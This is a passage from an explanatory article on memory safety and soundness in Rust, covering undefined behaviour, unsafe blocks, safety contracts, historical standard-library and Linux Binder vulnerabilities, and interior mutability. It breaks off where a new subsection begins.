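# Unsafe escape hatches and soundness holes in Rust and other memory-safe languages

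## What memory safety and soundness mean

A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to access. In C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers, programmers have to ensure this by hand. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Swift and Rust use compilers and run-time checks to stop ordinary code from corrupting memory. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, does much of this checking before the program runs, which makes it fast enough for work traditionally done in C.

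Memory-safe languages usually contain escape hatches, which are deliberate gaps in the guarantee that let a programmer do what the safety checks would forbid. In Rust the main one is the keyword `unsafe`. A soundness hole is an accidental gap, a defect in a library or compiler that lets code that uses only the safe parts of the language corrupt memory.

Such gaps matter because attackers use them. Memory corruption accounts for about 70% of reported security vulnerabilities in low-level systems, according to *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter of Brown University's interactive Rust textbook.

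### Memory errors

A running program keeps its data in two regions, the stack and the heap. The stack holds the local variables of each function call and shrinks when the call returns. The heap holds data whose size may not be known until the program runs. The program requests a block of heap memory, receives a pointer to it (its address), and frees the block when finished.

A spatial memory error is an access outside the bounds of a block of memory. The classic example is a buffer overflow. Suppose a C program reserves eight bytes for a user name and copies in whatever the user types. A twelve-byte name fills the eight bytes and overwrites the next four, which may hold another variable or part of the address where the program will resume when the current function ends. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can control what the program does. The Morris worm of 1988 broke into machines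 partly by making a server write past the end of an array, as O'Reilly's *Why Rust* recounts.

A temporal memory error is an access to memory at the wrong time, and the standard example is the use-after-free. A program frees a block but keeps a pointer to it. Another part of the program then requests memory, perhaps to store a session key, and receives the same block. A read through the old pointer returns the key, and a write corrupts it.

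Most definitions of memory safety start from these two but differ on what else to include. Van Oorschot's *Memory Errors and Memory Safety* (2023) treats protection against spatial and temporal errors as the fundamental level and places uninitialised variables, memory leaks and data races on further levels. (A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory at once without coordination and at least one of them writes.) *Safety*, the glossary for Carbon, an experimental successor to C++, also requires a memory-safe language to rule out uninitialised reads and confusion between types. It does not require the language to rule out every data race, arguing that the security evidence so far does not show a need for this.

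In *There is no memory safety without thread safety* (2025), Ralf Jung, who works on proofs of language safety, takes the opposite view. He shows a short Go program in which a data race makes the machine treat the number 42 as an address. A language that permits such races therefore offers memory safety only to programs without them. Jung would drop the finer categories and ask only whether a language's programs can have undefined behaviour.

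### Undefined behaviour

Undefined behaviour is an operation that the language forbids and for which the compiler guarantees nothing. Once it occurs, the language no longer defines what any part of the program does, including parts with no visible link to the faulty line. People often wrongly take the term to mean "whatever the processor happens to do".

Jung's earlier *Do we really need Undefined Behavior?* (2021) describes a C program that requests three separate heap blocks and stores the number 1 in each. The program then moves the pointer to the second block forward 32 bytes, well past the block's end, and writes 40 there. In Jung's run, the third block is at exactly that address. When compiled with Intel's C compiler, the program prints the same address for the third block and the stray pointer, but it prints 1 as the content of the block and 40 as the content at the stray pointer.

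No memory cell can hold both values. The result comes from the optimiser, the part of the compiler that rewrites code to run faster. C forbids using a pointer into the second block to reach the third, so the optimiser may assume that the third block still holds 1 and print 1 without reading the memory. Jung found similar results with two other widely used compilers, GCC and Clang. If a compiler could not assume this, it would have to reload variables from memory after any write that might have landed outside its intended block, and even basic optimisations would become difficult.

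Rust has the same kind of optimiser. In *"What The Hardware Does" is not What Your Program Does* (2019), Jung shows a Rust program that checks whether a one-byte number is below 120, equal to 120 or above 120. The result should always be true, but it comes out false for a byte that the program never initialised. Rust's rules describe an imaginary computer, the abstract machine, on which a byte is either a number from 0 to 255 or "uninitialised". Comparing an uninitialised byte is undefined behaviour, so the compiler doesn't have to treat the byte as having the same value each time it is used.

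Undefined behaviour can also have no noticeable effect for years. Google's *Undefined behavior*, part of a guide to unsafe Rust, warns against assuming that code is fine because it works, because a new compiler version or a harmless edit elsewhere may change the outcome. Testing is therefore a weaker check for undefined behaviour than for ordinary bugs.

*Behavior considered undefined*, a page of the official Rust reference, lists the forbidden operations. They include data races and merely producing an "invalid value", such as a reference to freed memory or a Boolean that holds neither 0 nor 1. The page warns that the list is incomplete, because Rust has no formal model that defines what unsafe code may do.

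### Ownership and borrowing

Rust prevents use-after-free errors in safe code mainly through ownership. Every piece of heap data has exactly one owner, a variable, and Rust frees the data when that variable goes out of scope, normally at the end of the block that declares it. If the program assigns the data to a second variable, ownership moves to that variable, and the compiler rejects any later use of the first. Without this rule, both variables would own the data and the program would free the same memory twice, which is also undefined behaviour.

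It would be clumsy to hand over ownership every time a function needs to look at something. Rust therefore has borrowing: code can take a reference, a pointer that gives access without ownership. A shared reference, written `&`, permits reading, and any number of them may exist at once. A mutable reference, written `&mut`, permits writing as well, but while it is in use no other route to the same data may be. (Some special types allow writes through shared references under extra rules.)

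The following program, adapted from Brown University's *References and Borrowing*, breaks the rule:

```rust
fn main() {
    let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
    let num = &v[2];
    v.push(4);
    println!("Third element is {}", *num);
}
```

The variable `v` is a vector, a list that can grow, and `num` is a shared reference to its third element. The vector has room for three elements. To add a fourth, `push` must request a larger block of memory, copy the elements over and free the old block, so `num` would point into freed memory. The last line would then be a use-after-free, even though the program never explicitly frees anything. Rust's compiler rejects the program with error E0502 because `push` needs to borrow `v` as mutable while a shared borrow is still in use.

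The correction is to swap two lines:

```rust
fn main() {
    let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
    let num = &v[2];
    println!("Third element is {}", *num);
    v.push(4);
}
```

The borrow checker, the part of the compiler that enforces these rules, relies on the fact that `push` needs a mutable reference to `v`, not on how vectors grow. It would therefore reject the first program even if the vector had spare room and the push were harmless. Rust rejects some programs that would have run correctly, which is one reason it needs an escape hatch.

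Rust mostly relies on run-time checks to enforce array bounds, which borrowing does not cover. In an example from van Oorschot, a program that tries to read the ninth element of an eight-element vector either panics (a controlled stop) or receives the value `None`, depending on how the programmer wrote the access. It does not read past the end in either case.

### Lifetimes and traits

The corrected program compiles because the lifetime of `num` ends at the print line. A lifetime is the part of a program during which a reference is sure to point to valid data. Within a function the compiler works lifetimes out for itself. Where references pass between functions, the programmer sometimes has to name them, as in this pair from Sim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound*:

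```rust
fn foo<'a, 'b>(v: &'a i32) -> &'b i32 { v }      // rejected
fn bar<'a: 'b, 'b>(v: &'a i32) -> &'b i32 { v }  // accepted
```

Both functions take a reference to an integer (`i32`) and return it. The names `'a` and `'b` stand for lifetimes. The first function takes a reference valid for `'a` and returns it as valid for `'b`, though nothing guarantees that `'a` lasts at least as long as `'b`. The second adds the bound `'a: 'b`, read as "`'a` outlives `'b`", which the compiler checks at each call.

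Programmers can leave out bounds that follow from the types, which are called implied bounds. For example, a reference with lifetime `'a` to a reference with lifetime `'b` is valid only if `'b` outlives `'a`, so the compiler adds that condition. The lifetime `'static` covers the entire run of the program. If safe code could relabel a short-lived reference as `'static`, it could cause a use-after-free.

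A trait is a set of types that all provide certain methods, much like an interface in Java. The standard library's `Hash` trait, for example, covers types whose values can be converted to a number for fast lookup. A function declared with `<T: Hash>` accepts any type `T` that implements the trait, and the compiler checks this at each call. A trait can also require each type to specify another type, called an associated type. When the concrete type is known only at run time, a program can use a trait object, written with `dyn`, which pairs the value with a table of its type's methods for that trait.

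### Soundness

A language or library is sound if no code that uses only its safe parts can cause undefined behaviour. This is hard for a library's author to guarantee because it covers every safe program that anybody could write with the library, including absurd and hostile ones. A function callable from safe code is unsound if any permitted use can cause undefined behaviour, even if nobody has ever used it that way.

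`str::repeat`, in Rust's standard library, was once such a function. It builds a string from several copies of another. For several versions, it multiplied the string's length by the number of copies without checking for overflow. If the product was too large for the machine's integers, it wrapped round to a small number, so the function reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. A program that let strangers choose the string and the count might have been in danger, but one that used `repeat` only to draw a line of forty dashes was not.

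In *What constitutes a vulnerability?*, the developer withoutboats objects to official vulnerability notices for defects of this sort, because an attacker can't exploit one until a programmer writes the dangerous call. The essay points out that C's basic operators already allow the same kind of misuse, and nobody files a notice for each of them. That is a fair point about the risk to users today, but the essay also grants that a malicious contributor could deliberately add such a call to an open-source project, and that the maintainer might accept it unaware. An unsound function that nobody has yet misused can therefore still be useful to a saboteur.

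Soundness is also a much weaker guarantee than correctness. Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe* lists deadlocks, memory leaks, integer overflow and logic errors among the things that safe code may still do. The *Rustonomicon*, Rust's handbook on unsafe code, also counts deleting the production database as "safe". A type that implements `Hash` should give equal values equal hashes. If it does not, hash-table lookups may return wrong results or never finish, but they must not cause undefined behaviour.

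Soundness also does not guarantee security. The Rust Security Response Team's *Security Advisory for Cargo (CVE-2026-5222)* (May 2026) described a flaw in Cargo, the tool that downloads Rust packages. Cargo ignored the ending `.git` when it compared the web addresses of certain package registries, so it treated two different registries as one. An attacker who could publish on one registry and controlled the other's address could make a user's Cargo send them that user's access token. The conditions were rare, and the team rated the severity low. The flaw could leak credentials without any memory error, so no borrow checker would have caught it.

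### What the guarantee rests on

Alex Kladov's *Memory Safety Is …* (2025) argues that memory safety belongs to an implementation and cannot belong to a language on paper. Kladov imagines a copy of C whose manual declares that every undefined operation stops the program. By the usual definitions the new language is safe, yet nobody has built anything that makes it so. What counts, on this view, is whether the compiled program can ever do something that its source code does not allow, crashes aside. For a Rust program, that depends on several components that the programmer mostly takes on trust:

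- The compiler has to reject every program that breaks the rules and translate the others faithfully. It sometimes fails: Sim and colleagues studied 30 reports, most of them filed since 2022, of the official compiler accepting code that it should arguably have refused.
- The standard library supplies vectors, strings and much else, and contains unsafe code, for which its authors and not the compiler answer. `str::repeat` was a failure at this level.
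- Other people's packages, which Rust calls crates, may contain unsafe code too. One mistake in one crate is enough, since undefined behaviour affects the entire program.
- Code in other languages, which Rust reaches through a foreign-function interface, follows rules that Rust's compiler cannot check. Java and other high-level languages share this weakness, because their run-time libraries often include parts in C or C++.
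- The operating system has to keep other processes out of the program's memory, and the build tools have to produce the program that the source describes. Some systems also offer a special file, `/proc/self/mem`, through which a program can overwrite its own memory. Rust's *Module io* classes that file as an outside entity that the guarantee does not cover, even when the program itself does the writing.
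- The hardware has to store and return what the program wrote. Rust's documentation puts people with physical access to the machine in the same class as `/proc/self/mem`.

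## Unsafe blocks and the safe functions built on them

Safe Rust cannot express some operations that low-level software needs, such as a memory allocator handing out raw addresses or a device driver writing to fixed ones. Rust allows these operations in unsafe code, where the programmer rather than the compiler is responsible for some of the safety rules. Programmers usually keep this code short and wrap it in functions that safe code can call, so people who never write `unsafe` still run a lot of it. In 2024, Amazon Web Services put the number of unsafe functions in the standard library at about 7,500, according to Slashdot's *Verify the Rust's Standard Library's 7,500 Unsafe Functions*.

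### What the keyword permits

The keyword `unsafe` permits five operations that safe code may not perform, which Cook, Delmas and colleagues, in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, list:

- Reading or writing through a raw pointer. A raw pointer is a bare address with no lifetime and no guarantee that it points to valid data. Safe code may create one but may not follow it.
- Calling an unsafe function. Most functions written in other languages count as unsafe.
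- Using a mutable global variable, which another thread could be changing at the same moment.
- Reading a field of a union, a type whose fields all occupy the same memory. A program could store an integer there and read the same bytes back as a Boolean.
- Implementing an unsafe trait, which is a trait whose methods or guarantees other unsafe code relies on.

Rust's other checks still apply inside an unsafe block. The compiler enforces types, ownership and borrowing, and indexing `v[10]` in a three-element vector still causes a panic. The earlier program that kept a reference to a vector's element while calling `push` fails with the same error inside an `unsafe` block. To get past the borrow checker, the programmer has to turn the reference into a raw pointer, which the compiler doesn't track. Rust's rules about which references may exist at once still apply to that code, but breaking them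 causes undefined behaviour instead of a compiler error.

Calls to unsafe functions are by far the most common of these operations in buggy code. In *CULPA*, Chen, Lu and colleagues examined 22 Rust packages with reported memory-safety bugs from 2025 and extracted 558 such calls and 85 uses of raw pointers. Of the calls, 468 went directly to the standard library.

Depending on where it appears, the `unsafe` keyword either imposes a duty on other programmers or is a programmer's statement that they have met such a duty.

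| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `unsafe { ... }` | The author of the block vouches for the operations inside it. |
| `unsafe fn` | Callers have to meet conditions that the compiler cannot check. |
| `unsafe trait` | Anyone who implements the trait has to meet such conditions. |
| `unsafe impl` | The author vouches that a type meets an unsafe trait's conditions. |
| `unsafe extern { ... }` | The author vouches that the block describes functions from another language correctly. |
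| `#[unsafe(no_mangle)]` | The author vouches for an attribute that affects how the program's parts are joined. |

The standard library's unsafe trait `Send` marks types whose values can safely move to another thread. The compiler implements it automatically for most types, but a programmer can also implement it by hand with `unsafe impl`. If the type isn't actually safe to move, safe code that uses it can cause a data race.

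The 2024 edition of Rust made the last two forms compulsory. (An edition is a version of the language's rules that each crate chooses for itself.) In older editions, a programmer can write plain `#[no_mangle]` above a function to make the compiler keep the function's name unchanged in the compiled file. If the function is called `malloc`, the name of C's memory allocator, the rest of the program might call it to allocate memory. A crate on an older edition can therefore cause undefined behaviour without containing the word `unsafe`.

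Foreign functions had a similar gap. To call a C function, a Rust programmer first declares its arguments in an `extern` block. A wrong declaration is dangerous, but older editions required `unsafe` only at the call, which might look correct. The 2024 edition also requires it on the `extern` block. The programmer can then mark individual functions in the block as `safe`, which lets safe code call them directly.

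### Safety contracts

A safety contract is the set of conditions under which an unsafe operation is free of undefined behaviour. One example is the contract of `set_len`, an unsafe function of the standard vector type `Vec`. A vector has a capacity, the number of elements its memory has room for, and a length, the number it currently holds. `set_len` only overwrites the length. Its contract requires that the new length not exceed the capacity and that every element up to the new length already contain a valid value.

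By convention, an unsafe function's documentation has a "Safety" section that lists the conditions callers must meet. Programmers who call the function explain why those conditions hold in a comment beginning with `SAFETY:`. The compiler doesn't check either text.

One of the bugs that Chen and colleagues describe, RUSTSEC-2025-0105, comes from a crate that provides a buffer for passing data between threads. Reduced to its essentials, the faulty function looks like this:

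```rust
pub fn make_buffer<T: Copy>(size: usize) -> Box<[T]> {
    let mut v = Vec::<T>::with_capacity(size);
    unsafe { v.set_len(size) };
    v.into_boxed_slice()
}
```

The first line of the body reserves memory but writes nothing to it. The second satisfies one condition of the contract, since the capacity is at least `size`, but breaks the other, so the caller receives `size` values that were never written. If `T` is the Boolean type, merely producing those values is undefined behaviour, and a caller can trigger it without using unsafe code.

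Chen and colleagues examined 64 memory-safety bugs from 39 security advisories of 2023 to 2025 and traced every one to code that broke a contract stated in the standard library's documentation. In 27 cases the code could go outside the bounds of a block of memory, and in 26 it could use memory that didn't hold a valid value. Another seven involved misaligned pointers (Rust and some processors require a four-byte number to start at an address divisible by four), and the last four involved null pointers.

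The result of 64 out of 64 is less complete than it sounds because the four categories leave out problems such as data races. Chen and colleagues also point out that contracts work best for raw pointers and unsafe functions, where a programmer can state conditions for each use. The safety of changing a global variable depends on what every other thread in the program is doing, so no condition on that line alone is enough. For an unsafe trait, the conditions are whatever the trait's designer intended.

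The Rust Project's accepted goal *Improving Unsafe Code Documentation in the Rust Standard Library* describes inconsistent safety documentation and unsafe functions with no "Safety" section. When the conditions for calling a function safely aren't written down, programmers can't reliably meet them and reviewers can't check them.

### Why a hole is not confined to its block

Because the keyword is easy to search for, one might hope to audit a Rust program by reading only its unsafe blocks. The following small vector type, which holds up to eight bytes, shows why this doesn't work:

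```rust
mod small {
    pub struct SmallVec {
        data: [u8; 8],
        len: usize,
    }

    impl SmallVec {
        pub fn new() -> Self {
            SmallVec { data: [0; 8], len: 0 }
        }

        pub fn push(&mut self, x: u8) {
            assert!(self.len < 8);
            self.data[self.len] = x;
            self.len += 1;
        }

        pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> Option<u8> {
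            if i < self.len {
                // SAFETY: len is never more than 8.
                Some(unsafe { *self.data.get_unchecked(i) })
            } else {
                None
            }
        }
    }
}
```

The method `get` compares the index with `len` and then calls `get_unchecked`, which reads an element without the usual bounds check, so its caller must ensure that the index is within the array. The type is sound as written because `len` starts at 0, only `push` changes it, and `push` panics if the vector is full.

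Now suppose a colleague adds a method:

```rust
pub fn grow(&mut self, extra: usize) {
    self.len += extra;
}
```

This is all safe code, and the compiler accepts it. But a program can now call `v.grow(100)` and then `v.get(50)`. The index 50 is below `len`, so `get` reads a byte outside the eight-byte array. The unsafe block hasn't changed, but the `SAFETY` comment above it is now false because it relied on an invariant, a condition that all the surrounding code has to preserve.

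Because `data` and `len` are private, only code in the module `small`, or in modules nested inside it, can change them. If `len` were public, any user of the crate could change it, and `get` would be unsound however carefully the module was written. A reviewer therefore has to read the whole module, including its safe functions.

`Vec` has the same problem. Its `set_len` function only assigns a number to a field, so the compiler would have accepted it as safe, but it is marked unsafe because of what other functions later do with that number. Some Rust developers want to extend this idea to fields, so that writing to a field like `len` would require `unsafe`. They were still debating the design on the Rust Internals forum in July 2026.

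#### The VecDeque flaw

Rust's standard library once contained a bug of this kind in `VecDeque`, a queue that can grow and shrink at both ends. The bug is listed as CVE-2018-1000657 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of security flaws. `VecDeque` keeps its elements in a ring buffer, a block of memory in which the slot after the last one is the first. One slot always stays empty so that the code can tell a full queue from an empty one. A buffer with eight slots can therefore hold seven elements.

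The method `reserve` makes room for additional elements. It compared the number of slots the queue would need, including the empty one, with `self.capacity()`, which leaves the empty one out. If a queue had eight slots and needed exactly eight, the method compared 8 with 7 and took the branch for a buffer that has to grow. The buffer was already big enough, so it stayed the same size.

`reserve` then called an unsafe function meant to rearrange the elements after the buffer has grown. When the queue wrapped round the end of the buffer, this function could copy the elements at the start to slot 8, where the added memory would have started. But the buffer had not grown. Slots are numbered from 0, so slot 8 was the first position past the end, and the copy overwrote whatever the program kept there.

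A demonstration program written entirely in safe Rust used this to change the privilege level in a user record. It placed the record directly after the queue's buffer on the heap, added three elements to the queue and called `reserve(4)`. After one more `push_back`, the record's user number had changed from 1000 to 0, the administrator's number on Unix systems, even though the program had never declared the record as mutable.

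Rust's developers fixed the bug by replacing `self.capacity()` in the comparison with `old_cap`, the true number of slots. They changed only safe code. A reviewer who read only the unsafe function could have seen that it relied on the buffer having grown, but would have had to read its caller to learn that the buffer might not have grown.

#### The Rust Binder flaw

The same thing happened in the Linux kernel in 2025. Android processes communicate through Binder, and Rust Binder is a version of its kernel driver written in Rust. A process can request a notification from Binder when an object in another process dies. The driver keeps these requests in a linked list, where every item stores the addresses of the items before and after it.

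The driver removed items from this list with an unsafe method. Removing an item changes the addresses stored in its neighbours, so no other thread may be changing them at the same time. The method's contract therefore requires the item to be in the given list, to which the caller has exclusive access, or in no list at all. In the `SAFETY` comment, the programmer reasoned that nobody ever put an item into another object's list, so one of these two conditions had to be true.

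Ryhl (2025), in the kernel patch *rust_binder*, explains what this overlooked. When an object died, a function called `release` handled its list as follows, in simplified form:

```rust
let death_list = take(&mut inner.death_list);
drop(guard);
for death in death_list {
    death.set_dead();
}
```

The variable `guard` represents a lock, which lets only one thread at a time use the object's data. While holding the lock, the function moved all the items into a temporary list of its own. It then released the lock by dropping `guard` and went through the temporary list. Meanwhile, another thread could take the lock and call the unsafe method to remove one of these items from the original list. Because the item was now in the temporary list, both threads could change the same addresses at once. The programmer's premise may well have been correct, since the temporary list belonged to no other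 object. But the conclusion didn't follow, because the item could also be in the temporary list.

The patch includes a crash log from an Android 16 kernel, which had tried to use an invalid address. Ryhl's correction takes items off the original list one by one while holding the lock:

```rust
while let Some(death) = inner.death_list.pop_front() {
    drop(guard);
    death.set_dead();
    guard = lock();
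}
```

After the patch, no item is still in a list when the lock is released, so the old comment is now true. The patch replaces three lines with three others, none of them unsafe code.

The flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue, MITRE's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025), is dated 16 December 2025, and the newsletter *Rust’s First Linux CVE* describes a loud reaction to the news. *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) in the OSV vulnerability database rates its severity 7.8 out of 10, for an attacker who already has limited access to the device. Ryhl's patch documents crashes and memory corruption, not a working attack. Still, the bug needed no unusual or hostile caller, only two parts of one driver running with unlucky timing. A reader would have had to understand both parts and the lock to see it.

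### Unsound functions

`make_buffer`, the version of `SmallVec` with `grow`, and the old `VecDeque::reserve` are all unsound. Rust's developers treat an unsound function as a bug even if no program misuses it.

Callers of an unsafe function have a contract to read, but the language guarantees that callers of a safe function don't need one. If a call to a safe function leads to memory corruption anyway, the fault must lie with that function or something it depends on. *Project Zero*, the Rust Project's plan to repair the language's known soundness problems, therefore aims to fix all of them, "however obscure".

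C puts more of the responsibility on the caller. Its standard function `memcpy` copies a given number of bytes from one place to another, and the manual requires the caller to make sure that both are large enough. If a program passes too large a number, the bug is in the program, not in `memcpy`. In Rust's terms, nearly every C function that takes a pointer is an unsafe function. C has no safe subset, so Rust's notion of soundness doesn't apply to C functions.

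A Rust library that offered `memcpy` as a safe function would have to change it. Its maintainers could add checks, or they could mark the function `unsafe` and document its contract, which would fix the defect without changing any machine instructions. Programs that already misused the function would still be broken, but the bug would now be in those programs rather than in the library.

### How functions become unsound

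*Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough record of memory-safety bugs in Rust's early years. It covers 186 bug reports, including every memory-safety CVE for Rust up to the end of 2020, and all but one of the bugs needed unsafe code somewhere. Rust's memory-safety guarantee therefore largely held for code that neither uses the `unsafe` keyword nor depends on code that does. Many of the 186 reports were of unsound functions that made a memory error possible, with no evidence that the error had occurred in any program.

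Xu and colleagues distinguish three typical kinds of bug. One arises because Rust frees memory automatically. For example, if unsafe code copies the raw bytes of a vector, two variables own the same heap block and Rust frees it twice. Another occurs in functions that, like `make_buffer`, do something unsafe internally without checking their arguments.

The third kind involves traits and generic code, which works for many types. A programmer might write `unsafe impl<T> Send for Holder<T> {}` to state that a container can move between threads whatever it contains. This is true for integers but false for an `Rc`, a pointer whose reference count can become wrong when two threads update it at the same time. Tests that use only integers will not reveal the problem.

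Such mistakes still turn up, even in code that experts have reviewed for years. In November 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported several memory-safety bugs in `std` and `core`, the main parts of Rust's standard library. The lab found them with Hyenas, a research version of its AI-powered vulnerability scanner. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) says that some of them let entirely safe code cause undefined behaviour. It groups the causes by what programmers wrongly trusted when they wrote the unsafe code: other code not to panic, users' implementations to be correct, and the underlying system.

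#### Trusting code not to panic

A panic usually doesn't end the program at once. Rust first leaves the active functions one after another and frees what their variables own, which can run more of the program's code. A program may also catch the panic and carry on. This is dangerous if the panic interrupts unsafe code while its data is in an inconsistent state. Consider a method that empties a vector:

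```rust
pub fn clear(&mut self) {
    for i in 0..self.len {
        unsafe { ptr::drop_in_place(self.ptr.add(i)) };
    }
    self.len = 0;
}
```

The loop destroys each element by running its clean-up code, which Rust calls `Drop`. If that code panics on the third element, the last line never runs and the vector keeps its old length. When Rust later frees the vector, it destroys the first two elements a second time. Saving the length in a local variable and setting `self.len` to 0 before the loop prevents this. A panic would then leave some elements undestroyed, but that only leaks memory, which safe Rust permits.

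Crates still have bugs of this kind. RustSec's *Advisories with keyword 'memory-safety'*, from the main database of security notices for Rust packages, lists several cases from September 2026 alone. They include the `clear` methods of `skiplist` and `ringbuf`, which can both use or free memory twice if an element's `Drop` panics.

Before version 1.52.0, the standard library had a related bug in `Zip`, which steps through two sequences in parallel. CVELogic lists the bug as CVE-2021-28876. For speed, `Zip` fetched elements through an unsafe method whose contract allows only one request per position. If one of the sequences panicked at certain points, `Zip`'s record of its position could be wrong, and it could request the same position again. For a sequence that hands over ownership of its elements, this would create two owners of one value.

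#### Trusting other people's implementations

A safe trait describes what its methods should do, but nothing forces an implementation to do it. Unsafe code must therefore avoid undefined behaviour even when an implementation returns nonsensical results, such as the unequal hashes mentioned earlier.

The standard library's `Read` trait is for anything that supplies bytes, such as a file or a network connection. Its `read` method writes bytes into a given buffer and returns how many it wrote. Before version 1.50.0, `read_to_end`, which collects all the bytes into a vector, did not check this number (CVE-2021-28875). If an implementation of `read` received a 32-byte buffer but returned 1,000, `read_to_end` could leave the vector with a length greater than its allocated memory.

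The simplest correction is to compare the returned number with the buffer's size. Rust's designers could also have made `Read` an unsafe trait, requiring implementers to guarantee an accurate count. `read_to_end` could then have relied on that count without checking it. But everyone who wanted to supply bytes would have had to write unsafe code, which is a large burden for saving one comparison.

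#### Trusting the underlying system

Much of the standard library calls the operating system and interprets the results. A function might call the system to fill a buffer, then set a vector's length from the byte count it returns. This repeats the `read_to_end` mistake with a number that comes from a kernel, a driver or a system library. The function's author may have tested it on only one version of one system, where the results were always valid.

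An October 2026 RustSec advisory concerns a related mistake in `wasapi`, a crate for Windows audio. Windows describes a sound format with a structure that can stand alone or form the beginning of a longer one. The crate's function for interpreting it takes a reference to the short form and can read past its end. The extra data may be there if the structure came from Windows, but the function also accepts structures that the caller built in safe code, which may lack it.

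Of the three kinds of bug, this one makes it least clear where Rust's responsibility ends. A library can't defend itself against a kernel that writes to the wrong addresses, but it can check that a returned length fits the buffer, so that an oversized length causes a panic instead of corrupting memory.

Bae concludes that the first two patterns remain difficult despite being familiar, and that bugs at the system boundary can now be found. An earlier public contest to prove parts of the standard library correct had found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* took this as an endorsement of the library's existing tests. FORGE found several such bugs in the same library, so their absence from the contest's findings probably reflects which functions and properties the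 contestants chose to prove.

### Counting vulnerabilities

Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, argues that CVE totals for Rust and C don't measure the same thing, because programmers treat potential memory-safety flaws differently in the two languages. A Rust library can receive a CVE for an unsound function, whereas in C a CVE would appear only when a particular application called the function in a dangerous way. Kobzol is responding to critics of Rust, who sometimes cite its CVEs as proof that it is no safer than C.

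*What constitutes a vulnerability?* argues that CVEs for Rust and its libraries give too negative a picture of the language, because its author knows of none that describes more than an unsound function. That is no longer true of all Rust CVEs. The Binder flaw was in a finished driver, and its patch records real crashes, so dismissing every Rust CVE as theoretical would now understate the problem.

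According to Slashdot, Amazon Web Services reported 57 soundness issues in Rust's standard library over three years, but only 20 CVEs. The result of a comparison with C would change almost threefold depending on which figure was used.

RustSec tries to separate the cases by labelling some notices "Vulnerability" and others, which are for information only, "Unsoundness". On 26 October 2026, it published notices of both types for the `zstd` crate, which handles compressed data. One of the vulnerabilities allowed a damaged input to make the crate reveal uninitialised memory. An attacker who supplies the input could trigger this without any help from the programmer.

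However, the labels are not a reliable guide to danger, and a count of only the "Vulnerability" notices will still include some flaws that almost no program can trigger. RustSec also gave that label to the September bugs in `skiplist` and `ringbuf`, which occur only when an element's clean-up code panics.

Comparisons within one large project avoid part of the problem, because the same people decide what to report for every language. Vander Stoep (2025) reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen below 20% of vulnerabilities in Google's Android for the first time, as Google wrote more of its new code in memory-safe languages. A share can also fall because other kinds of flaw become more common, so the number of flaws per line of code is more informative. Chen and colleagues cite an Android figure showing about a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line in Rust than in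 equivalent C and C++ code. Differences in the age and purpose of the code could account for some of this gap, but are unlikely to account for all of it.

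## Interior mutability and the rules on shared memory

Safe Rust lets a piece of data have many readers or one writer at any moment, but not both. This rule prevents use-after-free errors. The compiler also relies on it to make programs faster, so unsafe code that breaks it can go wrong even if every address it uses is valid.

Villani, Hostert and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Borrows*, illustrate this with a small function:

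```rust
fn write_both(x: &mut i32, y: &mut i32) -> i32 {
    *x = 13;
    *y = 20;
    *x
}
```

Under the rule, `x` and `y` cannot point to the same integer, so the write to `*y` cannot change `*x`. The optimiser may therefore remove the final read and make the function always return 13. But unsafe code can make two mutable references from one raw pointer and pass both to the function. These references are aliases, meaning they point to the same memory. The function then returns 20 without the optimisation and 13 with it.

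An optimisation isn't supposed to change what a program does. Rust makes this kind of aliasing undefined behaviour, so if an optimisation changes the behaviour of a program that does this, the fault lies with the unsafe code. The compiler can therefore optimise `write_both` without analysing the rest of the program.

### How Rust permits shared data to change

Some programs need several pointers to data that changes. The standard library's `Rc` pointer, for example, lets several parts of a program own one value. It stores a count of the owners next to the value and frees both when the count reaches zero. The `clone` method copies an `Rc` and has to increase the count, but it receives only a shared reference.

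Interior mutability means changing data through a shared reference. Rust permits it only for data inside the type `UnsafeCell`. The optimiser normally assumes that data behind a shared reference stays the same, and `UnsafeCell` switches off that assumption for its contents. Its `get` method returns a raw pointer, and the programmer must ensure that accesses through the pointer don't conflict.

According to Rust's *Struct UnsafeCell*, two mutable references to the same data are still undefined behaviour when using `UnsafeCell`, and so are data races. Many pointers to one cell may exist, but a mutable reference to its contents must never overlap in time with another reference to them.

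Most programmers use safe types built on `UnsafeCell`, which Rust's *Module cell* describes. They keep the rule in different ways:

- `Cell` gives out no references to its contents through a shared reference. Code can only copy or move values in and out, so changing the contents cannot invalidate anyone's reference. This suits small values such as numbers.
- `RefCell` gives out references but keeps track of them while the program runs. It panics if a new reference would break the rule.
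- `Mutex` lets only the thread that holds its lock reach the data. `Cell` and `RefCell` have no such protection, so threads cannot share them.

With a `RefCell`, the vector mistake becomes a run-time error:

```rust
let list = RefCell::new(vec![1, 2, 3]);
let first = list.borrow();
list.borrow_mut().push(4);   // panics
println!("{}", first[0]);
```

The compiler accepts this program, but `borrow_mut` panics because `first` is still in use. The vector never moves, and no memory error occurs.

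### Three misuses

#### Turning a shared reference into a mutable one

Suppose a programmer wants to count visits to a web page through a shared reference and doesn't use a cell:

```rust
pub struct Page { views: u32 }

impl Page {
    pub fn views(&self) -> u32 { self.views }

    pub fn record_view(&self) {
        let p = &self.views as *const u32 as *mut u32;
        unsafe { p.write(self.views + 1) };
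    }
}
```

The method `record_view` turns a shared reference into a writable raw pointer and writes through it. The write is undefined behaviour because `views` is not inside an `UnsafeCell`. Converting the pointer to a `&mut` reference first would still be undefined behaviour.

If a caller reads the number of views, calls `record_view` and reads the number again, the optimiser may assume that nothing has changed and reuse the first number. Here that only produces a wrong count. If the field held the length of a buffer and the method shortened the buffer, a later bounds check could use the old length and let the program read past the end.

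The fix is to make the field a `Cell<u32>` and write `self.views.set(self.views.get() + 1)`. This needs no unsafe code, and the optimiser must now allow for changes to the number.

#### Handing out two mutable references to one field

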